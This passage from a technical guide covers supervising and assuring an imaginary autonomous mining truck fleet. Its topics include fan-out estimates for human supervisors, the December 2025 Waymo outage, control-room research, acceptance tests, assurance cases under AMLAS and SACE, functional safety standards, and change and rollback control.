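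A simple rule is a weak baseline. An optimiser with a written objective and constraints can also find good plans, and engineers can test those plans by imposing alternatives. The coding agents in *Late Autumn* made their gains with ordinary, reviewable code, and conventional control produced more than the language models in the simulated chemical plant. Recognising a person in a camera image may require a neural network, but a dispatcher mostly works with quantities that already have names, such as queue lengths and travel times.

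Engineers can also use data to build readable models. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* describes a way to derive state machines from recorded signals and applies it to a simulated two-room home and to records from a heating network. The method looks for signals that help predict other signals, which the paper acknowledges does not prove causation. A readable model can therefore contain a false rule. It can also grow too large to understand, since a decision tree with 10,000 branches is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

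The mine can measure how much performance it would lose by choosing readability if it runs its best readable dispatcher and its best learned one on the same simulated shifts. A 1% loss would probably be worth accepting for explanations that people can check. If the loss were 23%, the mine would have good reason to use the learned dispatcher, provided that the permission rules stayed readable.

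## Checking that people can supervise the fleet

A faithful explanation is useful only if the human supervisor has time to read it. At the imaginary mine, one person watches 40 trucks, and nobody there yet knows whether one person can supervise that many. A designer can roughly estimate the number of machines one person can handle, known as fan-out, and then test the estimate with real supervisors.

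### Estimating how many machines one person can handle

The estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to understand its problem and put it right. Fan-out is then

FO = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each truck runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. After helping Truck 1, the supervisor can help ten other trucks before Truck 1 needs help again, so the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11.

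A supervisor with 11 trucks would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, a supervisor could have at most 7 trucks.

Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a machine spends waiting for attention (WT):

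FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each truck waits 1.5 minutes, the result is 10/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5. A truck may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. In a simulation where people supervised four military drones, including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of problems that people hadn't noticed. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated version, where people handled only exceptions.

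Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waiting time grows with the number of machines, so a designer can't measure it with 4 trucks and use the result for 40. Neglect time is also not fully objective. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time without making it more useful, and that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner.

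Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. For example, if a truck can run for 10 minutes but the supervisor checks it after 4, the simple formula gives 5 trucks instead of 11. A supervisor who expects it to run for 20 minutes may leave it stuck for 10.

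For one person to handle 40 trucks with the same interaction and waiting times, each truck would have to run for 39 × 2.5 = 97.5 minutes between problems. The mine can check this against its logs before it builds a control room.

### When many machines call at once

Fan-out relies on averages, which can hide a serious overload. Suppose each truck runs for 100 minutes between one-minute calls for help. Forty trucks keep the supervisor busy about 40% of the time. Then an hour of heavy rain cuts this neglect time to 20 minutes. The trucks could now make almost two calls a minute, but the supervisor can answer only one. A typical truck soon spends 20 minutes driving, 19 waiting and 1 getting help, so half the fleet is standing still. Averaged over a 12-hour shift, the supervisor is still busy less than half the time.

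Robotaxis in San Francisco had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that lights began to fail at about noon and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

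Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the state's rules as needing outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also reports 63 manual retrievals, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires.

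The cars handled most intersections well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts but had become a bottleneck, and the company was adapting them to its larger fleet.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. The number on duty isn't public, and Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of assistants to cars. A second queue formed on the hotline for emergency services, which city staff called 31 times. One person spent 53 minutes on hold. The people who knew which cars were blocking an ambulance therefore had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars.

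Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's filing attributes the slow answers to the number of requests, but a similar event could easily increase requests while weakening the connection that carries the answers. Cummings, who helped develop the waiting-time formula, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

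Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out. The company told ABC7 News that, with this information, the cars don't need to send a request at each dark light (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This is a better remedy than hiring alone. If 40 trucks send requests at once and each needs a minute of attention, the last one waits 39 minutes with one supervisor and still waits 19 with two.

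A mine has some advantages over a city because it controls its own roads, has no public traffic, and can hold trucks in lay-bys before they block anything. But the imaginary mine has one supervisor instead of a pool of assistants, and a storm or network fault can affect its whole fleet.

The mine could group identical requests. If ten trucks report the same slippery road, the screen should show one question and a list of the trucks. A wrong answer would then affect all ten, so the mine should let a group order slow or stop trucks but not restart them after a fault.

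Machines can also decide whether a question is worth interrupting a person for. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), this reduced the robots' total idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-come, first-served queue. At the mine, a truck with a minor sensor warning could finish its trip before calling. A truck that might be near a person should always stop and call immediately.

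### What researchers have found in control rooms

Calculations like these leave out much of what supervisors do. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) studied the job over six years at four Australian mining companies. She observed seven control rooms, some for manned fleets and some for autonomous ones, and informally interviewed more than 100 people, including mine staff, suppliers and educators. She also worked as a controller for five months. She acknowledges that her experience could have biased what she noticed, so she compared her observations with interviews, company audits and other research.

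Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, and two remote operations centres in Chile. They interviewed staff and held a focus group with people from three multinational mining companies. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of fieldwork with earlier research and 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents in Western Australia. These sources are good for finding problems but not for estimating how often they occur, because none is a random sample of shifts.

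**Workload.** Controllers who had worked with both kinds of fleet told Chirgwin that automation had added to their workload, although they had expected it to make their work easier. Some worked six hours, and occasionally a whole shift, without a break. Companies also required them to write reports by hand on events that the software had already recorded. In an interview for an earlier doctoral thesis on driverless trucks, one controller described looking after about 25 trucks while a colleague planned the roads and work areas. Judging by that one account, 40 trucks seems ambitious for a single supervisor.

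**Alarms.** Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and Cronin (2017) studied the introduction of semi-automated loaders at Northparkes, an underground mine in New South Wales. The loaders drive themselves but need a person to fill the bucket remotely. Operators had to acknowledge every fault message on their screens, including many that only an engineer needed. They became so used to this that at least one failed to react to a critical error. The mine then reduced the number of alarms.

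At the imaginary mine, three unnecessary alarms per truck per hour would mean 120 an hour. Acknowledging them at 10 seconds each would take 20 minutes of every hour. MSHRAC, a committee that advises the US government on mine safety research, has recommended studying how many alarms and decisions an operator can reasonably handle. The mine should measure this limit for its own operators rather than assume it.

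Northparkes crews also found that one person could run four loaders, but three were better because four were too tiring. This number doesn't apply directly to haul trucks, because filling a bucket remotely gives each loader a long interaction time.

**Screens.** The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a complete and accurate view of an autonomous machine's operation, but people can miss things that are on the screen. Before the collision at Wilpinjong, the operator was dividing their attention between three dozers. Four camera views for the selected dozer filled the main screen, while the other dozers had two small views each in a side panel. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that the video contained the information needed to foresee the collision, but the layout made it hard to notice.

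Drivers of manned vehicles have similar trouble. One driver, approaching a junction, couldn't find a truck's path on the display and was zooming out when the truck turned towards the vehicle. Another was looking at a screen between the front seats when the vehicle's safety boundary crossed a truck's lane. In both cases, the vehicles stopped within 10 metres of each other. A display is a poor source of urgent warnings if drivers have to zoom or look away from the road to use it.

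The supervisor also can't feel a slippery road and may have to wait for someone at the mine to report it. At Northparkes, the designers added a wheel-slip sensor and made the wheels on the screen change colour when they slipped. Operators asked for changes like this throughout the project, and the supplier kept staff on site to make them quickly.

In one of the Western Australian incidents, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres in front of a turning haul truck. The truck had to brake, but the light vehicle's driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. They infer this from a short report, but it is worrying because the same behaviour on a wet road could be fatal.

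**Training and manual skill.** Automation may increase the need for training, because supervisors have to understand the system's logic, what happens when they override it, and how to handle unexpected events. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend practising emergency procedures often, well beyond the point where people can first perform them. At one mine, dozer operators started with two machines and gradually worked up to four. A shortage of controllers can prevent such training, since a mine without enough staff to cover toilet breaks can't cover training days either.

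Manual skills decline without practice, but this matters only where people still need them. At the imaginary mine, someone has to drive a truck off the ramp when its software fails, so the recovery crew must keep practising. At a semi-automated longwall, which cuts coal along a wide underground face, workers alternate between the surface control room and the mine. This maintains their skills and gives them a break from the screens, but further automation will leave fewer underground shifts.

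### The controller's job in 2026

A controller for a manned fleet could leave many decisions to the drivers, but the controller of a driverless fleet has to deal with blocked trucks, network faults and requests to enter the site, often while talking by radio and telephone. Companies have also been moving control rooms from the mines to distant cities, which makes it harder for controllers to learn about road conditions and build good relationships with field crews. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, reports that mine operators are redefining roles and retraining workers.

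The need for controllers has grown quickly. A forecast quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put the world's driverless haul trucks at more than 1,800 by the end of 2025, but Singh counted 3,832 by July of that year. At 25 trucks per controller, those trucks would need about 153 controllers at any moment. With four crews to cover days, nights and time off, the industry would need more than 600. It can't easily hire that many, because a good controller needs both technical skill and knowledge of how a mine works.

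Some supervisors will also have to judge proposals from software, such as the language model at the imaginary mine. The proposals could save time on routine decisions, but supervisors would have to notice when a convincing one is wrong.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

A supervisor can like an explanation, understand it and still approve a bad decision, so researchers have to measure liking, understanding and decision quality separately. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues described earlier, explanations helped people correct data errors but didn't help them judge whole plans. Boggess and colleagues tested whether people understood their summaries, but understanding a summary doesn't show that someone would catch a mistake during a busy shift.

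An explanation can improve supervisors' overall score while making them worse at catching mistakes. Suppose supervisors judge 100 correct dispatch decisions and 20 wrong ones, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions accepted | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right judgements in total | 92 of 120 (77%) | 103 of 120 (86%) |

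The total rises because most decisions are correct and the explanations make supervisors more willing to accept all of them. But supervisors now accept 60% of the wrong decisions instead of 40%. This misplaced reliance would not show up in a study that reported only the total or a satisfaction score.

A test needs many wrong decisions to detect this effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, a mine needs nearly 100 wrong decisions with explanations and as many without. Twelve supervisors could each judge eight of each kind, though the mine would need more judgments if each person's answers tended to be alike. Some explanations should also be wrong, to test whether supervisors check the road before they accept the reason. For example, the screen could show a queue at Shovel 4 as the reason when the ramp is closed.

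### An acceptance test for the imaginary mine

The mine should test the supervisors and the screens together before relying on them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend that final validation measure results, workload and awareness of the situation, and include the users' own opinions. The imaginary mine could connect its real control room to 40 simulated trucks and have staff play the grader driver, the mechanics and the ambulance crew.

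Ten supervisors would each work three 12-hour shifts, including nights. Most of each shift should be uneventful, because a fault is harder to notice in the tenth quiet hour than in a short demonstration. The testers would introduce each of the following situations once per shift, without telling the supervisor when.

| Situation | Right response | Result that fails the design |
|---|---|---|
| A driver radios that a vehicle without a transmitter is stopped on the haul road, 600 metres ahead of the nearest truck. | Close the road. | Any closure takes longer than 45 seconds. |
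| A radio mast fails. Fifteen trucks stop and call together, and one is blocking an ambulance on the ramp. | Clear the ramp first. | The ambulance waits more than 3 minutes for the supervisor to deal with that truck. |
| Dispatch sends trucks to a broken shovel, and the screen gives a believable but false reason. | Reject the assignment. | Supervisors accept it in more than 3 of 30 trials. |
| Truck 12 waits unusually long at the ramp because Truck 30 is climbing slowly. | Leave both trucks alone. | Anyone overrides the permission rules. |

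The time limits should be based on the hazard rather than on how quickly people usually respond. The nearest truck is 600 metres from the hazard, travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a wet road. It needs 52 metres to stop, so it must receive the order within (600 − 52)/11.1 ≈ 49 seconds. The 45-second limit leaves 4 seconds for the order to reach the truck.

For each fault, the testers should record when it begins, when the supervisor notices it and when the supervisor acts. If supervisors notice late, the mine should change the alarms or the screen. If they notice quickly but act late because they are busy with other trucks, it should reduce the number of calls or add a second supervisor. The testers should also count wrong interventions, such as stopping a healthy truck or closing the wrong road. Otherwise a supervisor could do well on detection by stopping the fleet at every odd reading.

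The mine should also fail the design if anyone restarts a truck before the area is clear, or if the supervisor is busy more than 70% of the time in any hour outside the planned surge. The workload limit applies to each hour because a shift average could hide an overload like the one in the rain. Supervisors should also rate the system, but a design that meets any failure condition still fails, however highly they rate it.

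If all 30 closures are on time, the mine can claim with 95% confidence that supervisors would be late less than one time in ten, by the same calculation as for the brake tests. Even this is optimistic, because the trials involve only ten people, who know they are in a test. A failure rate of one in ten would be far too high if the supervisor were the only protection for a person on the road, so the trucks still need to detect the vehicle and stop by themselves.

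The mine must set these limits before the first shift and keep them after seeing the results. If the design fails, the mine should change it and repeat the trial with different fault times and, if possible, different supervisors, because retraining the same ten people until they pass would mostly teach them the test. It could also repeat the trial with 25 trucks per supervisor and add more only after the design passes at each number.

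## Making the safety argument and keeping it valid

The imaginary mine now has a proof of its permission rules, records of brake tests, monitors on its trucks and a trial of its supervisors. No single one of these shows that the mine is safe. An assurance case combines them into an argument for safety, so that an assessor can check each step and the mine's operators can later work out which steps a change has invalidated.

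### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can turn out false, such as "trucks do not collide on the ramp". Its context specifies the conditions, for example 40 trucks of one model, one map version and a speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour. The argument is the reasoning by which smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the smallest claims. The safety case should also record reasons, often called defeaters, why a claim could be false despite its evidence.

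Many engineers draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) add a black square wherever the writer must also justify confidence in an item. They mark a list of hazards this way because the argument fails if the list is incomplete.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group suggests up to three versions of the case: one after the requirements, one after the initial design and one just before the system enters service. Starting early is useful because a draft written at the design stage would show that only the permission prevents a head-on collision at the blind bend, and at that point the mine could still widen the road there cheaply.

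### A branch for the ramp

Two vehicles can meet on the ramp if the server admits both, if a truck fails to stop at the entrance, or if a person drives in without permission. The safety argument therefore needs four smaller claims, one addressing each of these causes and a fourth that the mine's staff will know when the assumptions behind the proof stop holding.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
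|---|---|---|
| The server never grants the ramp to two vehicles at once. | Proof of the permission rules | The program may differ from the model. |
| A truck without permission stops before the ramp. | 300 test stops, wet and dry | The tests can't exclude an overrun in 1 stop out of 100. |
| Trucks slow or stop when an assumption fails. | Monitor logs from trials with late messages and poor grip | Nobody may have written a rule for the next failure. |
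| People enter the ramp only with permission. | Training records for drivers and recovery crews | A pass in March says little about a night shift in November. |

The brake evidence is weaker than it looks, because if trucks stop at the ramp 50 times a day, a rate of 1 overrun in 100 stops means one every two days. The mine should move the stopping point well back from the ramp so that a small overrun does no harm. It can strengthen the training evidence by using the position logs to count how often manned vehicles cross the entrance without permission.

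### One false assumption

If the map puts the top of the ramp 30 metres too low, all four pieces of evidence fail together, because they all depend on the map. The proof still holds, but for a ramp that is 30 metres shorter than the real one. Trucks in the brake tests stopped inside their sections as drawn on the map, so some of them were standing on the real ramp. The monitor checks positions against the same map, so it reports no error. Drivers have learned to wait at the line on their screens, which is also on the real ramp.

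Suppose the assessor is 99% sure of each of the four claims, provided that the map is right. If the remaining doubts are independent, the assessor can be 96% sure that all four hold. A 5% chance that the map is wrong reduces this to 91%. Even if the proof, brakes, monitors and drivers were all perfect, the assessor could be no more than 95% sure.

The safety argument therefore needs a separate claim that the map is accurate, supported by evidence from someone who did not draw it. A second survey that uses the mine's base station would repeat any error in the station's position. A simpler check is to send a truck to the mapped top of the ramp and have someone look at where its rear wheels stand. To find other assumptions like this one, the mine can list every assumption beside the evidence that depends on it and first examine the one that appears most often.

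### AMLAS, for a learned component

The University of York has published one method for assuring a single learned component and another for a whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the component in six stages. It focuses on models that learn from examples with known answers before they enter service, such as the mine's travel-time predictor. A dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning fits the method less well, though the stages on requirements and data still help.

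**Scoping.** Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the component must meet. These can be fewer or looser if other parts of the system also protect against the hazards. Because the permission rules keep trucks apart, the predictor might have only one safety requirement, that the assignments based on its predictions cause no more than 10 encounters a day between trucks. Even this requirement is awkward to apply, because no single prediction causes an encounter.

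**Requirements.** Engineers turn the requirement into something they can measure on the model. In a car, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box drawn around a person may be at most 10% too large. The mine might require predictions to be within 2 minutes on 95% of trips. It would then have to show in simulation that encounters stay below 10 even with errors of this size.

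The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. The mine's logs are mostly from dry days and contain only trips that the old dispatcher chose. If the dispatcher avoided Shovel 4 in the rain, the logs contain no record of how long those trips take.

While training a model, developers record their decisions and test each candidate model on data it did not learn from. For dispatch, the candidate with the smallest average error may not cause the fewest encounters.

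To verify the chosen model, a sufficiently independent team tests it on data the developers have never seen. At a mine, trucks in the same queue have almost the same waiting time. Splitting the trips at random would put near-copies of the training examples into the test, so the team should set aside whole weeks of trips for testing.

**Deployment.** Engineers integrate the model into the system and test it there. Its forecasts now begin to affect the outcomes it predicts. If it forecasts no queue at Shovel 4, the optimiser may send ten trucks there and cause a queue.

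AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system and lists 34 pieces of safety evidence for one component.

### SACE, for the whole system

SACE has eight stages, and a fleet complicates every one.

| Stage | What engineers must do | What a fleet makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define where, and in what situations, the system may work on its own | Roads move daily, so the definition goes out of date. |
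| 2. Hazardous scenarios | For each decision, compare the real situation with the system's picture of it | Two trucks that may each be on or off the ramp give 16 combinations. Forty give about 10^24. |
| 3. Safe operating concept | State how the system must behave, including restricted operation after a failure | Some trucks may be restricted while others drive normally. |
| 4. Safety requirements | Pass requirements down to each part without losing their intent | Different companies write the requirements for different parts. |
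| 5. Design | Justify the redundancy, fault tolerance and monitors | Forty identical trucks share the same weaknesses, so they don't back one another up. |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for ways each part could go wrong, including errors that look believable | An old position report looks just like a new one. |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the system recognises its limits and has a plan for crossing them | A storm can take all 40 trucks past their limits together. |
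| 8. Verification | Justify the mix of tests and proofs, and show that it covers each requirement | Many faults appear only in one order of messages between machines. |

The seventh stage includes handing control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of about 35 seconds for a driver to steer steadily after taking over an automated car. One supervisor can't take over 40 trucks, so the mine has to plan for a controlled stop instead.

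SACE has two large gaps for this purpose. It doesn't explicitly cover several autonomous systems working together, and it covers only the work done before a system enters service. The mine can partly close the first gap by treating the whole fleet as one system and each truck as a part of it, so that "Report the position of the truck's rear" becomes a requirement that engineers pass down to each truck and check. To close the second gap, the mine needs change control.

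SACE also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Under Western Australia's code, an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a manned one, but the mine's operator still has to turn this standard into numbers.

### Standards that set failure rates

Engineers applying functional safety standards first work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, which determines its safety integrity level. Under the general standard, IEC 61508, a function that works continuously at level 1 must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Each higher level divides the permitted rate by ten.

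For software, however, nobody calculates the rate. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, explains that the standards instead prescribe very strict development methods. Engineers who follow them may treat dangerous software failures as negligible compared with random hardware failures. The report notes that this simplification is open to criticism. The simplification is especially hard to extend to a learned model, because much of the prescribed work is tracing requirements into code that people can read.

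The York methods give engineers a way to argue about data and training, which the standards lack, but no figure for how much the result reduces risk. A mine can use the standards to decide how much protection it needs and the York methods to examine the learned parts.

Norwegian petroleum practice avoids much of the difficulty by relying on independent barriers to stop control software failures from becoming accidents. If a control function has no integrity level, engineers must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once in 10 years. Where a person has to activate the barrier, Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend dividing the risk by at most 10.

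If the permission server had no integrity level, the mine could claim no better than one wrong grant in 10 years, or one collision in 100 years if the supervisor caught nine out of ten wrong grants. But the supervisor should get no credit at the ramp. If the ramp is 600 metres long and two trucks enter from opposite ends at 40 kilometres an hour, the stop order must reach them within 22 seconds, and the mine's own acceptance test gives supervisors 45 seconds to close a road. Brakes that independently prevented 99 collisions in 100 would improve the figure from one in 10 years to one in 1,000 years, but at the bend they can do this only at the lower speed limit.

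The Global Mining Guidelines Group similarly doubts that engineers can credit non-deterministic software, in which it includes machine learning, with much risk reduction. Independent conventional software or other controls must provide the rest. On this view, the mine should claim no safety benefit from its learned dispatcher.

Nuclear practice in Britain rests on two separate arguments, one that the developers worked well and the other that independent checks support confidence in the result. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), research for the nuclear regulator ONR, concludes that the regulator's principles remain sound for machine learning but that its detailed guidance needs interpretation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting the safety claims for nuclear robots to the autonomous parts and using proven technology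 for the rest.

International guidance on AI in functional safety is still unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, is a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim of "conformity" with it means very little. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The mine's arrangement is the second kind, because hand-written rules limit what a learned dispatcher can do. A successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026.

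### Do assurance cases confirm what people already believe?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

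Defenders reply that every method has this problem. An engineer who ticks off the clauses of a standard may be just as sure of the answer, and a written argument at least gives a critic specific steps to attack. Independent reviewers can also help, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that reviewers of high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation.

These replies are fair, but they depend on someone trying to break the argument. The York templates do little to encourage this, because they state each claim in its favourable form. One of them begins with the claim that engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios, which nobody can prove. A reviewer should instead assume that two trucks have collided on the ramp and find a way it could have happened with every document in the case still in order, such as the 30-metre map error.

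The mine can also estimate how many doubts its reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 serious doubts, another independently finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 12, or a third. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the serious doubts, there are about 30 in total. The two reviewers have found 18, so about 12 remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to notice the same obvious problems, as people with the same training often do.

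### Sorting changes by the evidence they cancel

A safety case describes the mine as it was on one day. After that, roads move, vendors update their software, and engineers retrain the models. Even a change that looks small can invalidate much of the evidence, so the case needs a rule for handling each kind of change.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually stands |
|---|---|---|
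| A road moves, within approved limits | The survey and the drivers' briefing | The proof, the brake tests and the software tests |
| A new intersection | The survey, the briefing, the deadlock proof and the traffic simulations | The brake tests, if they covered the slope and surface |
| A retrained dispatcher | Tests of the model and its explanations, the encounter rate, and perhaps the supervisor's workload | The proof of the permission rules, the survey and the brake tests |
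| New permission software | Tests of the program, its hours without failure and, if the rules changed, the proof | The survey and the brake tests |
| A new truck model | The brake tests, the truck's length and the minimum section lengths | The proof, if its assumptions still hold |

Engineers can't repeat a proof by hand every time a road moves, but they can prove the rules once for any layout that meets certain conditions and have a program check those conditions on each new map. Ordinary changes then need only a survey and a briefing, while a layout that fails a condition goes to the engineers.

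Some changes happen without anyone making them, such as tyre wear, dust on sensors and rock that gets wetter as the pit deepens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that such shifts are hard to notice in a complex environment and recommends monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. The mine should treat an alarm from such a monitor as it would any other change, and check which evidence still applies.

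### A new intersection

Suppose the mine builds a road from Shovel 2 that joins the crusher road just above the ramp. The software stays the same, but the program that checks the map finds a new 40-metre section between the intersection and the ramp. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour needs 52 metres to stop on a wet road, so it could enter this section and run onto the ramp without permission. Lowering the speed limit there to 34 kilometres an hour reduces the stopping distance to 39 metres. That leaves a margin of only 1 metre, so a lower limit or a longer section would be better.

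The intersection also breaks the deadlock proof. The mine reserves the lay-by at the top of the ramp for loaded trucks from Shovel 4. Trucks from Shovel 2 can now reach it too, and if one waits there, a truck climbing the ramp has nowhere to go. The model checker would find this deadlock only if the engineers ran it on the new layout. They could then bar the new traffic from the lay-by.

Once the layout passes, the mine still has to mark and survey the intersection and brief the drivers before it releases the map.

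### A retrained dispatcher

Retraining the dispatcher does not affect the survey or the brake tests, but it can invalidate the proof without warning if the proof relies on how the old dispatcher behaved. For example, the proof might assume that no more than two trucks will be at Shovel 4. If the permission rules block a third truck, the proof holds for any dispatcher, but if the old dispatcher simply never sent a third, the proof may no longer hold after retraining.

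Under AMLAS, the evidence from the data stage onwards needs renewing, including the verification data. Suppose the mine tests 20 retrained versions on the same weeks of data, none is an improvement, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The mine should therefore test each release on weeks of data that were not used to train or test any earlier version.

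The new data may also be skewed by the old dispatcher's decisions, a problem Markussen and colleagues call feedback loop bias. A dispatcher that overestimates the wait at Shovel 4 sends few trucks there, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake.

Models that keep learning during operation are harder to assure because their behaviour can change over time and become unsafe, according to the research for ONR. The mine should freeze its dispatcher between releases so that the evidence always refers to a known version.

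### Release and rollback

The mine can release a dispatcher in stages: silent running first, then one shovel's trucks, then the fleet. It needs to decide in advance how long each stage lasts and what will end it. Suppose the limit is 10 encounters a day and the new version really causes 14. The mine can't tell this from one day's count, because chance alone moves a count of 10 up or down by about 3. Over a week, the permitted rate would produce about 70 encounters, give or take 8, while the new version would produce about 98, so a full-fleet stage should last at least a week.

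Permission software can't share the ramp in this way, because two servers that both grant access to it could each admit a truck at the same time. The mine has to assign each section to only one server, or switch the whole fleet at once while it is stationary.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group advises mines to test after every software upgrade and to document a rollback procedure, which restores the previous version. Rolling back is fairly easy for a dispatcher but can be dangerous for a permission server, because if the old version restarts from yesterday's records, it may show the ramp as free while Truck 30 is on it. All trucks must stop before the rollback, and the restored version must rebuild its records from the permissions and positions that the trucks report.

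Maps are harder still to roll back, because the ground may have changed. If an excavator has dug away yesterday's route, the old map shows a road where there is now a hole. The safe response to a bad map is to close the area until someone has surveyed it again. The mine should also check that the safety evidence covers today's layout before relying on an old dispatcher as a fallback.

### Who answers for the evidence

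At the imaginary mine, one vendor holds the proof of the permission rules, the truck maker holds the brake data, and an integrator has tested the connections between their systems. The mine holds the survey, the radio measurements and the training records. According to the Global Mining Guidelines Group, other industries commonly build a system's safety case from separate cases for its subsystems, which clarifies who owns which argument and can reduce rework. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a similar approach in guidance on AI from DNV, a Norwegian assurance company.

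Separate safety cases can each be correct and still be inconsistent with each other. For example, when the server released the ramp too early behind Truck 30, the truck maker's and the server vendor's documents could both have been correct. Only someone who compared them would notice that one company was referring to the front of the truck and the other to the whole truck.

Each subsystem case should therefore list its conditions in measurable terms, such as "position reports refer to the rear of the truck and are at most 2 seconds old". Somebody has to sign for each condition, and it should be someone who can check it. The integrator can sign for which point on the truck the reports refer to, but the mine operator has to sign for their age, because that depends on the mine's radio network.

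The mine's operator should own the top claim because it is the only party that controls the roads, the people and the decision to stop work. It may also count as the fleet's manufacturer under the EU's Machinery Regulation. To own the claim, the operator needs access to the vendor's system. A vendor may reasonably refuse to hand over its source code, but the contract should let an independent assessor inspect it. The contract should also require the vendor to announce every update, identify the evidence the update affects and promptly report faults found at other mines.

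Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who judge a risk acceptable often don't bear it themselves. At the ramp, engineers and managers accept the risk, but the grader's driver bears it. The driver should be able to see the conditions the branch depends on and have the ramp closed when one of them no longer holds, such as when the line on the screen doesn't match the line on the road.
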